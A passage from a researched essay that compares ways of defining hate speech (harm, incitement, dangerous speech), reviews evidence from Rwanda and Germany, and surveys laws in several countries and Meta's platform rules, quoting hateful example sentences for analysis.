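Ishani Maitra replies that a speaker can acquire authority without holding any office if other people go along with him, as the silent passengers do in her subway example. This is plausible for some cases, but the passengers may be silent out of fear rather than because they are going along with him. McGowan's own answer, which Bousquet took up, is that a speaker can make racist remarks more acceptable without having any authority. If so, the effect depends a good deal on how others respond.

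Because of that dependence, the philosopher Quill Kukla doubts that acts and effects can be separated so neatly. What a speaker does in saying something depends on uptake, meaning how the audience takes it. In Kukla's example, a woman who manages a factory gives instructions in the proper form, but the male workers treat them as requests, so they become requests. If the audience's response helps determine which act took place, the act already includes an effect.

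The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Gelber and McNamara's interviews as a reason to be wary of the distinction, but they use the terms differently from McGowan. In their article on Australian law, "constitutive harm" is the damage done to targets and "consequential harm" is the risk that other people will adopt the prejudice. They would therefore class a target's depression as constitutive, while McGowan would class it as an effect. Their finding that harm to targets and influence on others are closely connected may well be right without being evidence against McGowan's view.

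Kukla's objection is more serious, but it does not show that the distinction is useless. Travellers and staff have to understand the hotel sign before it can work as a rule, but it can work even if nobody feels hurt by it. McGowan's approach therefore works well for employers, landlords and officials, whose words settle what others may do. When the speaker is a stranger on a bus or an anonymous account online, finding out whether the remark enacted anything would require looking at what other people did next. That brings back the questions about evidence that McGowan hoped to avoid.

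### Sentences A, B and C

Sentence B, "Arabs out of France", is close to what the man from Afghanistan heard at his place of business. It is assaultive when said to an Arab in the street, and the interviews suggest that it can hurt without a slur. On the constitutive version, the speaker matters more. A landlord who pins the sentence to his door excludes Arabs, but a teenager who sprays it on a bridge has no power to exclude anyone, unless Maitra or McGowan is right about how such power arises. An annotator who sees only the four words cannot tell which case it is.

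Sentence C, the claim that a named group is inherently inferior, does not always rank people, although it looks like the clearest example of speech that does. Calling a group inferior is different from giving it a lower status, and an eccentric who says it to an empty room has ranked no one. Whether the claim counts as hate speech on the causal version also depends on who hears or reads it. A courteous tone does not excuse the claim on either version, because polite words can injure people or, on a sign, exclude them.

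Sentence A, "Serve your country, burn down a mosque", would frighten many Muslims who read it, which is enough to make it hate speech under the causal version. If it circulates only among people who already hate Muslims, no target reads it, and the harm comes later, from someone who acts on it. Under the constitutive version, saying the sentence is itself an act, but that act is urging arson, which counts as hate speech under the incitement-based conception.

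Whether a statement is true matters less when hate speech is defined by harm than it does on Waldron's libel model. Many of Gelber and McNamara's interviewees complained about news coverage that focused on the bad side of their group, including crime and terrorism. Gelber and McNamara do not suggest that all such coverage is unlawful, but they think its cumulative effect can be profound. An accurate crime statistic like sentence E could add to that effect, so a rule based on harm to targets would need a separate exception to allow true statements.

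## Is hate speech incitement, and to what?

On the incitement-based conception, hate speech is wrong because of what it stirs other people to do or feel. The target need not hear it, so this conception handles sentence A, "Serve your country, burn down a mosque", better than the other two. But people use "incitement" for two different tests, one for incitement to lawless action, such as arson, and one for incitement to hatred, an attitude people can form without ever acting on it.

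### Incitement to lawless action

John Stuart Mill gave the classic example in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought a newspaper should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish a man who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The mob can act on the opinion before anyone has time to answer it.

American constitutional law now draws a similar line. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) began after a Ku Klux Klan leader invited a television reporter to film a rally on an Ohio farm. Twelve hooded figures, some armed, burned a cross. The leader said that if the government went on suppressing the white race, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". In a second film he said that Black people should be sent to Africa and Jews to Israel. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten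 years in prison under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may forbid someone to advocate force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and "likely to incite or produce such action". The first requirement means the speaker must intend the action. Ohio's law failed because it punished advocacy in general, so the Court did not have to decide how dangerous this speech was. It probably wasn't dangerous enough to punish, since only Klansmen and journalists were present and the threat was conditional and vague about timing.

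This test marks the limit of what an American government may punish. As a definition of hate speech, it would miss nearly everything that people ordinarily mean by the term. Sentence A urges a crime, but on a T-shirt it is unlikely to make anybody commit one immediately. Sentence B, "Arabs out of France", resembles the Klansman's remarks about Africa and Israel, and does not clearly urge a crime. The test also has no list of protected characteristics, so it would apply equally to a call to burn down a bank.

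### Incitement to hatred

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, requires states to prohibit by law any advocacy of "national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". It does not mention hatred based on sexual orientation or disability. It covers a broader range of results than the American test because it includes hostility.

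In its Camden Principles (2009), the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 proposed defining both "hatred" and "hostility" as "intense and irrational emotions of opprobrium, enmity and detestation" towards a group, and "incitement" as statements that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence. Taken literally, these definitions would make a speech incitement if it created an imminent risk that listeners would come to detest Arabs, for example, even if they never acted on that feeling.

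In October 2012, experts meeting in Morocco adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, which recommends the Camden definitions but adds a stricter test for criminal offences. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) sets out the test's six factors, and later UN guidance requires all six. Suppose one man says "Arabs out of France" to his brother over dinner, and another, a popular radio presenter, says it on air while crowds are gathering near an Arab neighbourhood after a stabbing.

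1. **Context:** the social and political situation at the time. Nothing about the dinner suggests trouble, whereas the stabbing and the crowds plainly do.
2. **Speaker:** his standing with the people he is addressing. The brother may have stopped listening years ago, but the presenter's audience trusts him.
3. **Intent:** negligence and recklessness are not enough. The man at dinner is airing an opinion. The presenter may claim that he was too, and a prosecutor would have to show that he meant to turn his listeners against Arabs.
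4. **Content and form:** how direct and provocative the words are, and what sort of argument comes with them. The four words are the same in both settings.
5. **Extent:** how public the speech was, how many people it reached and whether they had the means to act. The man at dinner had one hearer. The presenter had thousands, some of them already in the street.
6. **Likelihood, including imminence:** whether the speech had a reasonable chance of leading people to act against the group. Nobody need have acted, but the risk must be fairly direct. The dinner carries almost no such risk, and the broadcast carries a serious one.

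The private remark fails almost every factor, and the broadcast probably passes, though intent is the most doubtful. Because the sentence is the same in both cases, an annotator who sees only the text can assess only one of the six factors.

The sixth factor also brings Article 20(2) much closer to the American test, because a court must find a risk of "actual action", not just of private hatred in a listener. The Rabat experts proposed the six-part test only for crimes. They left less serious speech to civil suits or administrative penalties, and some of it without any legal sanction.

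Under either test, the audience's understanding matters more than the target's. A coded phrase such as sentence D can incite if its intended audience understands it, even if everyone else hears something harmless. Sentence F, in which a man uses a slur about himself, would rarely count as incitement, because he is not trying to turn anyone against his group.

### Dangerous speech

The American human rights scholar Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, defines dangerous speech as any expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or take part in violence against members of another group. To judge the risk, she considers the message, the speaker, the audience, the medium and the historical and social context. These overlap a good deal with the Rabat factors, but she does not require intent. Her definition also does not require hatred. For example, a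 woman who sincerely passes on a false rumour that a minority is planning a massacre may hate nobody, and her listeners may act out of fear.

RTLM, the Rwandan radio station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide, often appealed to fear. According to a content analysis cited in *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014), its most common inflammatory statements were reports of atrocities by Tutsi rebels, allegations of a Tutsi conspiracy, and claims that the rebels wanted power over the Hutu majority.

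Under Benesch's approach, speech can be dangerous even if it is true. Sentence E, an accurate crime statistic, might be more dangerous than a slur if someone read it to the crowd after the stabbing. Sentence C, the claim that a group is inherently inferior, might not be dangerous in a pamphlet that nobody reads. Benesch developed the approach to help people foresee and prevent violence, and she generally prefers answering dangerous speech to banning it. Her approach would be a poor substitute for a definition of hate speech, because it ignores speech that leads only to discrimination or that harms its targets without influencing anyone else.

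### Does speech lead to violence?

All these tests assume that speech can lead the people who hear it to commit violence. The most ambitious attempt to measure this is Yanagizawa-Drott's study of RTLM. Rwanda is hilly, so a village's reception of the station depended partly on whether a hill happened to stand between it and a transmitter. He compared villages within the same district, adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. His data covered 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages. He measured participation by prosecutions in local courts, which charged about 77,000 people with organised militia violence and 432,000 with individual violence.

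Participation was 12 to 13 percent higher where radio coverage was one standard deviation higher. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the station caused about 51,000 people to take part, roughly 10 percent of the total. In the militias, about 16,000 extra people took part because neighbouring villages had reception, and 6,000 because their own village did. Another station that did not call for killing had no such effect, which suggests that the content mattered, not just radio reception.

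Gordon Danning, a researcher at the American free-speech organisation FIRE, disputes these findings in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018). He points out that reception is not the same as listening. Many Rwandans farmed on slopes, where reception was better than at home, and people without radios listened at a neighbour's house. One militia member sat on his shop roof each morning to hear RTLM, then told everyone what he had heard. Danning also tested whether reception data helped predict a village's violence. Yanagizawa-Drott's model picked the more violent of two randomly chosen villages 64.4 percent of the time with the data and 64.5 percent without it.

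This is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks. A 12 percent difference could easily be real and still add little to predictions when villages varied for many other reasons. If people heard the broadcasts in villages that supposedly had no reception, comparing villages would tend to understate the radio's effect. Danning makes a stronger point when he suggests that the hills may have influenced both where people lived and what they could hear, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

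The political scientist Scott Straus was more cautious about the radio's effect. For *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he examined who could hear RTLM, what it broadcast and when, and interviewed perpetrators. Danning reports that Straus spoke to 210 of them, and that most had been recruited by people in their own area. The most extreme broadcasts also came after most of the killing. Straus rejected the popular belief that radio was a primary cause of the genocide, but found that it had some effects in combination with other causes. In a 2019 version of the study, he thought that broadcasts had instigated certain attacks, especially around the capital. This is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, which attributes 90 percent of participation to other causes.

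How the station influenced people is less clear. After the president's assassination in April 1994, RTLM became in effect the voice of the new government. It told Hutus that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsis, and that those who refused to join in would count as accomplices of the enemy. It also broadcast the whereabouts of particular victims. Someone might act on these broadcasts out of fear, or to steal a neighbour's cattle, without hating Tutsis any more than before. In an article for FIRE, Danning distinguishes broadcasts that helped people who were already killing from speech that makes ordinary people hate. The Rwandan evidence is much stronger for the claim that speech can incite action than for the claim that it does so by creating hatred.

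The best-known evidence from social media comes from Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz's *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), a study of 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany over about two years from 2015. When anti-refugee posts were common on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD, attacks rose more in towns with heavier Facebook use than in otherwise similar towns. The link largely disappeared during internet or Facebook outages, which makes it harder to argue that the towns with heavier use were simply more hostile to refugees all along.

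Facebook did not publish how many people used it in each town, so Müller and Schwarz estimated this from activity on particular pages, including Nutella's. An outage stops people from organising an attack as well as from reading posts, so the result does not show that the posts persuaded anybody. Other studies broadly support the link. In *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that wider use of a social network in Russian cities led to more ethnic hate crime, but only where nationalist feeling was already strong. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz later studied a German law that made platforms remove hateful posts, and found a small reduction in attacks on refugees in places with more far-right social media users.

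Prior attitudes mattered in older media too. Danning describes a study of Nazi radio in which antisemitic broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had historically been strong and reduced them where it had been weak. The same speech can evidently have opposite effects on different audiences, which is a good reason for the Rabat test to include context. It also means that nobody can work out from these studies how likely a given sentence is to cause violence.

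### Does the test come too late?

Waldron's "slow-acting poison" is a problem for any test that requires imminent danger. RTLM went on air in July 1993, nine months before the genocide. Danning describes how, in those months, it often called Tutsi rebels, and sometimes Tutsis in general, cockroaches and presented them as a threat to the Hutus' existence. It began to call explicitly for killing only after the president's death on 6 April 1994. A strict imminence test would probably have allowed most of the earlier broadcasts. It would have forbidden the later ones, but by then the government was organising the massacres and was very unlikely to prosecute its own supporters.

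The usual reply is that a looser test would endanger dissent. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1925 that "every idea is an incitement", because anyone who believes an idea may act on it. If gradual influence counted as incitement, a government could punish almost any opinion by predicting where it would lead. Justice William Douglas quoted Holmes in his concurring opinion in *Brandenburg* and recalled that American courts had used a looser danger test to uphold convictions of people who opposed the First World War. The Rabat experts found that in many countries real inciters went unpunished while the authorities used vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. Rwanda's president was among RTLM's strongest backers until his death, so a broader law in 1993 might well have been used against the station's critics instead.

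I think this reply succeeds against prison sentences for speech with only slow effects.

It is weaker against milder measures, such as an official's public answer or a platform's decision to remove a post, because these do much less to a dissenter. It also does not show that slow effects are unreal. The studies of Rwanda and Germany could not settle that question, because they compared places over months or a few years, and prejudice may build up over decades. Anyone mainly worried about gradual damage to a group's position would do better to rely on the dignity-based conception than to broaden "incitement" to cover it.

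### Likelihood when nobody knows the audience

When a user asks an AI assistant for a speech blaming Arabs for a stabbing, the speech has no audience yet. The assistant can see the content, but it knows only what the user reveals about the other five Rabat factors.

An assistant that assumed the worst audience would have to refuse to write Mill's sentence about corn dealers, because somebody could always read it to a mob. It might write even sentence A if it assumed a typical user, since few people who ask for such a sentence have a mob to read it to.

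Likelihood makes more sense as a rate. An assistant gives roughly the same answer to everyone who sends the same request, so its developer is choosing a policy for all of them. Suppose 10,000 people ask for the speech about the stabbing, and five of them intend to read it to a crowd. The developer must weigh how much the text would help those five against how much a refusal would harm the other 9,995, who may include novelists, teachers and moderators. Sentence B would help the five very little, because they could easily write its four words themselves. Fifty speeches, each adapted to the grievances of a different town, might help them a good deal. These figures are invented, and a developer would struggle to find real ones, because it seldom sees what happens to a text after the user copies it.

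Sometimes the request supplies the missing facts. If a user wants a leaflet for people who are meeting outside a named mosque tonight, the assistant knows almost as much as a policeman standing outside the corn dealer's house in Mill's example. Most requests are less specific, leaving the assistant little to judge except the words.

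## Which conception does each country's law use?

A court usually knows who spoke, where and to whom. Hate speech laws differ over which of those facts matter. The differences match the three conceptions fairly closely, although few countries' laws use only one.

### Germany

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code, *Incitement to hatred*, uses two conceptions of hate speech. Its hatred clause punishes anyone who incites hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group or another part of the population, or who calls for violent or arbitrary measures against it. Its dignity clause punishes anyone who attacks the human dignity of others by insulting, maliciously disparaging or defaming such a group. Under either clause, the speech must also be capable of disturbing the public peace.

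German courts read both clauses narrowly. In *4 StR 129/11* (2011), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) defined inciting hatred as trying to produce or strengthen an emotionally heightened hostility, beyond mere rejection or contempt, by means suited to that purpose. At a rally of the far-right NPD in Bochum, the defendant had attacked "multiculti madness" and chanted a rhyme telling a criminal "Ali" to go home fast. The court upheld his acquittal. Much of his speech was about politicians, and his words did not have to be read as a direct attack on the foreigners living in Germany.

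The dignity clause is harder to satisfy than its wording suggests. In 2002 three members of a nationalist association put up large posters in Augsburg advertising a campaign to send foreigners home, "for a German Augsburg worth living in". The local courts fined them, reasoning that the posters denied foreigners the right to live in the city as equals. In *1 BvR 369/04* (2010), the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) set the convictions aside. It accepted that speech attacks human dignity when it treats people as inferior beings with no right to live as equals in the community, but held that insulting their honour is not enough. Because human dignity always takes precedence over free speech in German law, courts may not weigh the two against each other and must give especially careful reasons for finding an attack on dignity. The court also approved the practice of treating the slogan "Ausländer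 raus" ("foreigners out") as such an attack only in combination with further circumstances. Waldron, by contrast, used "Muslims Out!" as a standard example of an attack on dignity.

Both courts ask how a reasonable and unprejudiced audience would understand the words, not what the speaker privately meant or how the targets understood them. If the words are ambiguous, a court may convict only after giving sound reasons for rejecting the innocent readings. It may rely on a hidden message only if the audience could hardly avoid inferring it, so a coded phrase like sentence D is difficult to punish.

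Truth is not a formal defence under section 130, but the BGH held that people must usually put up with true statements, even damaging ones. False claims of fact get much less protection. An article in JUSTICE explains that when a conspiracy theory mixes factual claims with value judgments, German law treats it in cases of doubt as protected opinion, though it may still be punishable under section 130.

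### Canada

Canada's criminal law makes it an offence to wilfully promote hatred against an identifiable group. James Keegstra, an Alberta schoolteacher, was prosecuted for teaching his pupils that Jews were treacherous and had invented the Holocaust to gain sympathy. In *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld the offence by four votes to three. The prosecution must show that the speaker meant to promote hatred or knew that this was practically certain to result, but not that anyone came to hate the group. Truth is a defence. The majority justified the law by the injury to targets as well as by the influence on others, but injury to targets is not an element of the offence.

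*Saskatchewan v. Whatcott* (2013) concerned flyers attacking gay people, which William Whatcott had distributed. The case was brought under a provincial human rights code, and the penalty was compensation rather than prison. The code prohibited material that exposed people to hatred, or that "ridicules, belittles or otherwise affronts the dignity of" them. The Supreme Court kept the part about hatred and struck out the rest. The code's purpose was to prevent discrimination, and the court thought ridicule could hurt people without making others likely to discriminate against them. The test is now whether a reasonable person, aware of the context, would think the material likely to expose the group to detestation and vilification. The court found that two of the four flyers did. It rejected truth as a defence because a speaker can use true statements to promote hatred.

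*Whatcott* therefore moved Canadian law away from dignity and towards incitement, and Parliament has now done the same. Its *Bill C-9* (2026), the Combatting Hate Act, defines hatred as an intense and extreme emotion "clearly associated with vilification and detestation", which is nearly the wording of *Keegstra*. The government's original bill had a weaker definition, without the word "extreme". Under the Act, a statement does not promote hatred solely because it "discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends". Neither humiliation, which is close to what the dignity-based conception is about, nor hurt, which is part of the harm-based one, is therefore enough for a conviction.

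Canada's hate crime Act received royal assent on 18 June 2026 and came into force on 18 July, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada’s stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026). The Act makes it an offence to wilfully promote hatred by publicly displaying a swastika, SS bolts, a noose or the symbols of a listed terrorist organisation. It also makes it a separate offence to commit another crime out of hatred, and forbids intimidating people on their way into places of worship. The government dropped a plan to let prosecutors bring hate propaganda charges without the Attorney General's consent.

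The most disputed change was the repeal of a defence for good-faith opinions on religious subjects or texts. CCCC's *Bill C-9* (2026), a commentary by a Canadian organisation for Christian charities, reports that neither house restored it, despite appeals from lawyers, civil liberties organisations and many faith groups. *Canada passes hate crime bill after repeal of religious texts defence* (Colsy, 2026) relays faith leaders' warning that Christians who cite scripture on sexual morality could face prosecution. The Act expressly permits religious and political statements on matters of public interest, provided the speaker does not wilfully promote hatred, but this adds little because such a speaker would not have committed the offence anyway. The old defence, too, could only help someone who had already met every element of the offence, and a preacher who merely reads out a verse has not.

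### The United States

American law went in the opposite direction. The Supreme Court has never expressly overruled *Beauharnais*, the 1952 group libel decision that Waldron approves of, but its later decisions leave it with almost no legal force.

*R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) began when teenagers burned a cross in a Black family's yard. A city ordinance banned symbols that a person had reason to know would arouse anger or alarm on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. The Minnesota courts had limited it to "fighting words", face-to-face insults likely to provoke violence, which the state may ban. The Supreme Court still struck the ordinance down because it singled out fighting words about the listed characteristics. Nearly every other country's hate speech law requires a list of this kind.

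In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a state may still ban cross burning intended to intimidate, since such an act is a threat of violence, whatever else it expresses. But a jury may not infer the intention from the burning alone, because a Klansman who burns a cross at a rally may be celebrating his beliefs, while one who burns it on a neighbour's lawn is probably threatening the neighbour.

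The U.S. government refused to register the name of The Slants, an Asian American rock band, because a statute barred trademarks that disparage people. The name, a real instance of sentence F, was a slur the band had chosen to weaken it as an insult. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Court unanimously struck down the ban.

Under these cases and the *Brandenburg* test for incitement, governments can punish threats and calls for immediate crime, but not expressing contempt for a group. U.S. law uses the harm-based conception mainly for threats and harassment, where the target's fear matters, and makes almost no use of the dignity-based conception.

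### The European court and the treaties

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether national convictions are compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but does not itself define a crime of hate speech. It usually applies Article 10, under which a state may restrict speech if the restriction is necessary in a democratic society and proportionate. Sometimes it applies Article 17, which denies protection to anyone who uses the Convention's rights to destroy the rights of others. The court then does not need to weigh the speaker's interests. In *Norwood v. United Kingdom* (2004), it used Article 17 to dismiss a complaint from a man who had displayed a poster reading "Islam out of Britain" beside a picture of the burning Twin Towers.

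*Féret v. Belgium* (2009) was an Article 10 case about the leader of a far-right party who had handed out leaflets with demands such as sending unemployed non-Europeans home. A Belgian court gave him community service and a suspended prison sentence, and barred him from standing for election for ten years. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the penalty by four votes to three. It held that incitement to hatred need not involve a call to violence or any other crime, and that insulting or ridiculing a group could be enough. By contrast, Canada's Supreme Court removed ridicule from the Saskatchewan code four years later.

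In *Vejdeland v. Sweden* (2012), the court upheld the convictions of men who had left leaflets in school lockers describing homosexuality as a "deviant" tendency that damaged society. The leaflets did not call for hateful acts, but the court considered the allegations serious and noted that the pupils were young and had not chosen to receive them. In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the court extended responsibility to a politician who had failed to remove other people's comments about Muslims from his Facebook page. The court often calls such speech incitement, but it does not consistently require evidence that the audience would do anything. Its reasoning in *Féret* is easier to understand as protecting dignity.

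The European Union's 2008 Framework Decision requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred on grounds of race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. A state may limit the offence to speech that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or likely to disturb public order. Germany had to change its law because the old version did not expressly cover incitement against individual members of a group, as BUG's *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code* explains. Sexual orientation and disability are not on the EU's list. In 2021 the European Commission proposed making hate speech an area of EU criminal law, which could have led to a longer list, but the proposal cannot pass unless every government agrees. They had not agreed by January 2024, when the European Parliament urged them to act.

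The United Nations convention against racial discrimination (1965) covers more racist speech than most national laws. Article 4 requires states to punish the spreading of "ideas based on racial superiority or hatred", regardless of how the ideas are expressed or their likely effect. But it also requires states to have due regard to free expression, and the United States ratified the convention with a reservation that excludes any duty to restrict protected speech.

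### South Africa, Japan and Australia

South Africa's Equality Act forbade words that could reasonably be understood as showing a clear intention to be hurtful, to be harmful or incite harm, or to promote hatred. Jon Qwelane, a newspaper columnist, had written a column praising Robert Mugabe's hostility to gay people and comparing same-sex marriage with marrying animals. In *Qwelane v. South African Human Rights Commission* (2021), the Constitutional Court removed "hurtful" as too vague and too broad. It also held that the speech must show both of the remaining intentions, to harm or incite harm and to promote hatred. The court still found that Qwelane's column was hate speech. The Act is a civil law, and courts judge intention by how a reasonable reader would understand the words, so a writer's claim that he meant well is not a defence.

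The South African court combined harm with incitement and dropped hurt feelings from its definition of hate speech. Its decision resembles *Whatcott* in that respect, although the history of apartheid gives the country an unusually strong reason to worry about dignity.

Japan's 2016 Act declares that discriminatory speech against people of foreign origin is unacceptable, but it does not ban such speech or set penalties for it. It directs national and local governments to respond with education and advice. It covers only people who live in Japan lawfully, and their descendants. Its definition includes inciting others to exclude these people from the local community, so a version of sentence B is a central case. The city of Kawasaki later added fines for repeat offenders.

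Australia's civil rule against racist speech, which Gelber and McNamara defended, is the clearest harm-based rule among these regimes. Before 2025, federal criminal law was limited mainly to violence. That year, Parliament added criminal offences of threatening force against groups and advocating damage to places of worship, and made it easier to convict people who advocate violence.

After an attack on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach killed 15 people in December 2025, the Australian government proposed a federal crime of racial vilification. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 34, 2025-26* (2026) explains that a speaker would have had to intend to promote racial hatred or to spread ideas of racial superiority, in public and in a way that would make a reasonable member of the targeted group feel intimidated or fear for their safety. The offence therefore required both an intention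 directed at the audience and an effect on the target. Quoting a religious text for religious teaching was a defence, but truth was not. The constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey warned that an accurate account of atrocities committed by people of a particular nationality could promote hatred of them. The Executive Council of Australian Jewry thought the draft was too narrow, partly because it left out sexual orientation and disability.

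The government dropped the vilification offence to win Liberal votes. The Parliament of Australia's *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Criminal and Migration Laws) Bill 2026* (2026) records that both houses passed the rest of the bill on 20 January. The Act increases penalties for advocating violence, creates an aggravated offence for preachers and other leaders who advocate it, and introduces a power to ban "hate groups". The same Jewish council welcomed the Act as a step in the right direction (ECAJ, 2026). Canberra Daily's *‘It is what it is’: PM shuts down future race hate laws* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, saw little prospect of reviving the dropped offence.

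### The regimes compared

The European Convention has no row below because the Strasbourg court reviews convictions under other laws.

| Regime | What must be shown | Does likelihood matter? | Is truth a defence? | Groups covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 130(1) | Incitement to hatred, a call for violent or arbitrary measures, or an attack on human dignity | Yes: the speech must be capable of disturbing the peace | Not formally, but courts usually tolerate true statements | National, racial, religious and ethnic groups; other parts of the population |
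| Canada, criminal law | Wilful promotion of hatred outside private conversation | No | Yes | Groups defined by race, religion, origin, age, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or disability |
| Saskatchewan code after *Whatcott* | Exposure to hatred, as a reasonable person would judge it | Yes | No | Groups defined by the code's grounds of discrimination |
| United States | Incitement to imminent lawless action, or a true threat | Yes for incitement; a threat need not be likely to succeed | No separate defence | No special list |
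| EU Framework Decision | Intentional public incitement to violence or hatred | Each state may decide | Not specified | Race, colour, religion, descent, national or ethnic origin |
| UN racial discrimination convention | Spreading ideas of racial superiority or hatred, or incitement | Not for ideas of superiority | Not specified | Racial and ethnic groups |
| South Africa, Equality Act after *Qwelane* | Apparent intention both to harm or incite harm and to promote hatred | No proof of actual harm needed | No, though good-faith accurate reporting is exempt | A long, open-ended list |
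| Japan, 2016 Act | Threats, severe insults or incitement to exclusion; no penalty | No | Not specified | Lawful residents of foreign origin and their descendants |
| Australia, civil rule | A public act because of race, reasonably likely to offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate | Yes: the likely effect on the group | Not alone, though fair and accurate reports are exempt | Race, colour, national or ethnic origin |
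| Australia, criminal law | Advocating or threatening violence or certain property damage | For advocacy, the speaker must at least be aware of a substantial risk | No | A broad list, including race, religion, sexual orientation and disability |

Sentence A, "Serve your country, burn down a mosque", would be risky to publish nearly everywhere except in the United States. It plainly incites violence under the EU's rule, and Australia now has an offence that fits it almost exactly. In the United States, it would probably be lawful on a T-shirt, but it could be a threat or incitement if a man with a petrol can shouted it at worshippers.

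The regimes differ most over sentence B, "Arabs out of France". German law would probably not treat the sentence alone as an attack on human dignity, and a Canadian prosecutor would struggle to prove that four words promoted an extreme emotion. But an Arab who complained under a law like Australia's civil rule would have a good case, because the sentence is likely to humiliate or intimidate Arabs, whatever its effect on others. The European Court of Human Rights might well uphold a conviction, given *Norwood* and *Féret*. That would not make the sentence criminal throughout Europe, since the court normally decides only whether a state may punish speech, not whether it must.

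For sentence C, the claim that a named group is inherently inferior, the UN convention is the strictest rule if the group is racial, and it applies even when the tone is calm. Germany's dignity clause also fits the claim well, although the prosecution would have to show that the speech was capable of disturbing the peace. In Canada, much depends on how the claim is worded. Describing people as animals or subhuman is strong evidence of hatred, but a dry essay about average ability might not be. In the United States, all these versions are protected speech.

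### Do governments use these laws against dissenters and minorities?

Authorities sometimes use hate speech laws against critics and activists. A Russian court gave the blogger Savva Terentyev a suspended prison sentence for writing that corrupt police officers should be burned in public ovens. It treated the police as a "social group" and convicted him of inciting hatred against them. French courts convicted activists of inciting discrimination for urging supermarket customers to boycott Israeli goods. In 2022, Indian police arrested Mohammed Zubair, a Muslim journalist and fact-checker, over a four-year-old tweet, under laws against promoting enmity between groups and insulting religion. He had recently drawn attention to a ruling-party spokeswoman's remarks about Muhammad.

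Canadian officials have also misapplied their country's hate propaganda law, though less severely. In her dissent in *Keegstra*, Justice Beverley McLachlin pointed out that officials had used the law to hold up Salman Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses* at the border, and that police had arrested people for distributing leaflets reading "Yankee Go Home". The majority answered that overzealous officials were not a reason to strike down a law that, properly understood, did not cover such material. That is a fair answer about what the law means, but police had still arrested people over the leaflets.

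A German ministry draft from January 2026, *RefE Schutz des Gemeinwesens* (2026), would let courts temporarily bar people from standing for election when sentencing them to at least six months in prison under section 130. In August, the Bundesrat put forward a bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Strafbewehrung der Leugnung des Existenzrechts des Staates Israel* (2026), that would punish denial of Israel's right to exist. A motion in the Bundestag would have the government examine when police search homes and seize devices in section 130 cases. In Australia, the Greens' justice spokesperson, David Shoebridge, feared that the 2026 law would apply to people who criticise Israel's actions in Gaza, according to Canberra Daily.

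Defenders have two good replies. The first is that careful drafting prevents some abuses. Terentyev's conviction depended on treating the police as a "social group", an open-ended category, and a closed list of protected characteristics would not include them. The European court ruled in favour of Terentyev in 2018 and the French activists in *Baldassi v. France* (2020). The second reply is that repealing hate speech laws might do little for dissenters under a determined government. Russia stopped treating most first offences of inciting hatred as crimes at the end of 2018, but in 2022 it created an offence of discrediting the army and used it against opponents of the war in Ukraine.

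However, the court victories came about ten years after the speech. Requiring the Attorney General's consent, as Canada does, may stop weak cases sooner, but it lets a politician or political appointee control which cases go ahead.

These examples show that abuse happens, but not how often. Nobody seems to have counted what share of prosecutions across countries are aimed at dissenters or minorities, and well-known cases are bound to be unusual. A law that is open to such abuse can also miss many of the people it was meant for. Hoven and Witting (2024), in *Antisemitische Volksverhetzung*, studied how German authorities enforce section 130 and found considerable practical problems in prosecuting antisemitic incitement.

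## How do social media platforms define it?

Social media companies may forbid speech that the law allows. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not companies, so Facebook can remove a post that no American court could punish. Whoever wrote it can still publish the same words elsewhere. Companies have their own reasons to go further than the law. Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, begins with the belief that people "connect more freely when they don't feel attacked" for who they are. People who feel attacked may leave, which costs Meta money whether or not they have lost any standing as equals.

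A very large platform is hard to replace, however, so a removal there may silence someone almost as effectively as a legal ban. This is a reason to hold platforms to something like the standards that apply to governments. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, applies international human rights standards to Meta, although the parties to the treaties behind those standards are states, not companies.

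### Meta's current rule

Meta defines hateful conduct as "direct attacks" on people, rather than ideas or organisations, because of a protected characteristic. The protected characteristics are race, ethnicity, caste, national origin, religious affiliation, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. Age also counts if the attack refers to another protected characteristic as well.

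Meta defines "attack" by listing examples, so a moderator doesn't have to decide whether a post hurt anyone. According to the Future of Free Speech (2023), a free-speech think tank, Facebook first defined the word in August 2018, when it sorted attacks into three tiers. Meta's policy now has two tiers.

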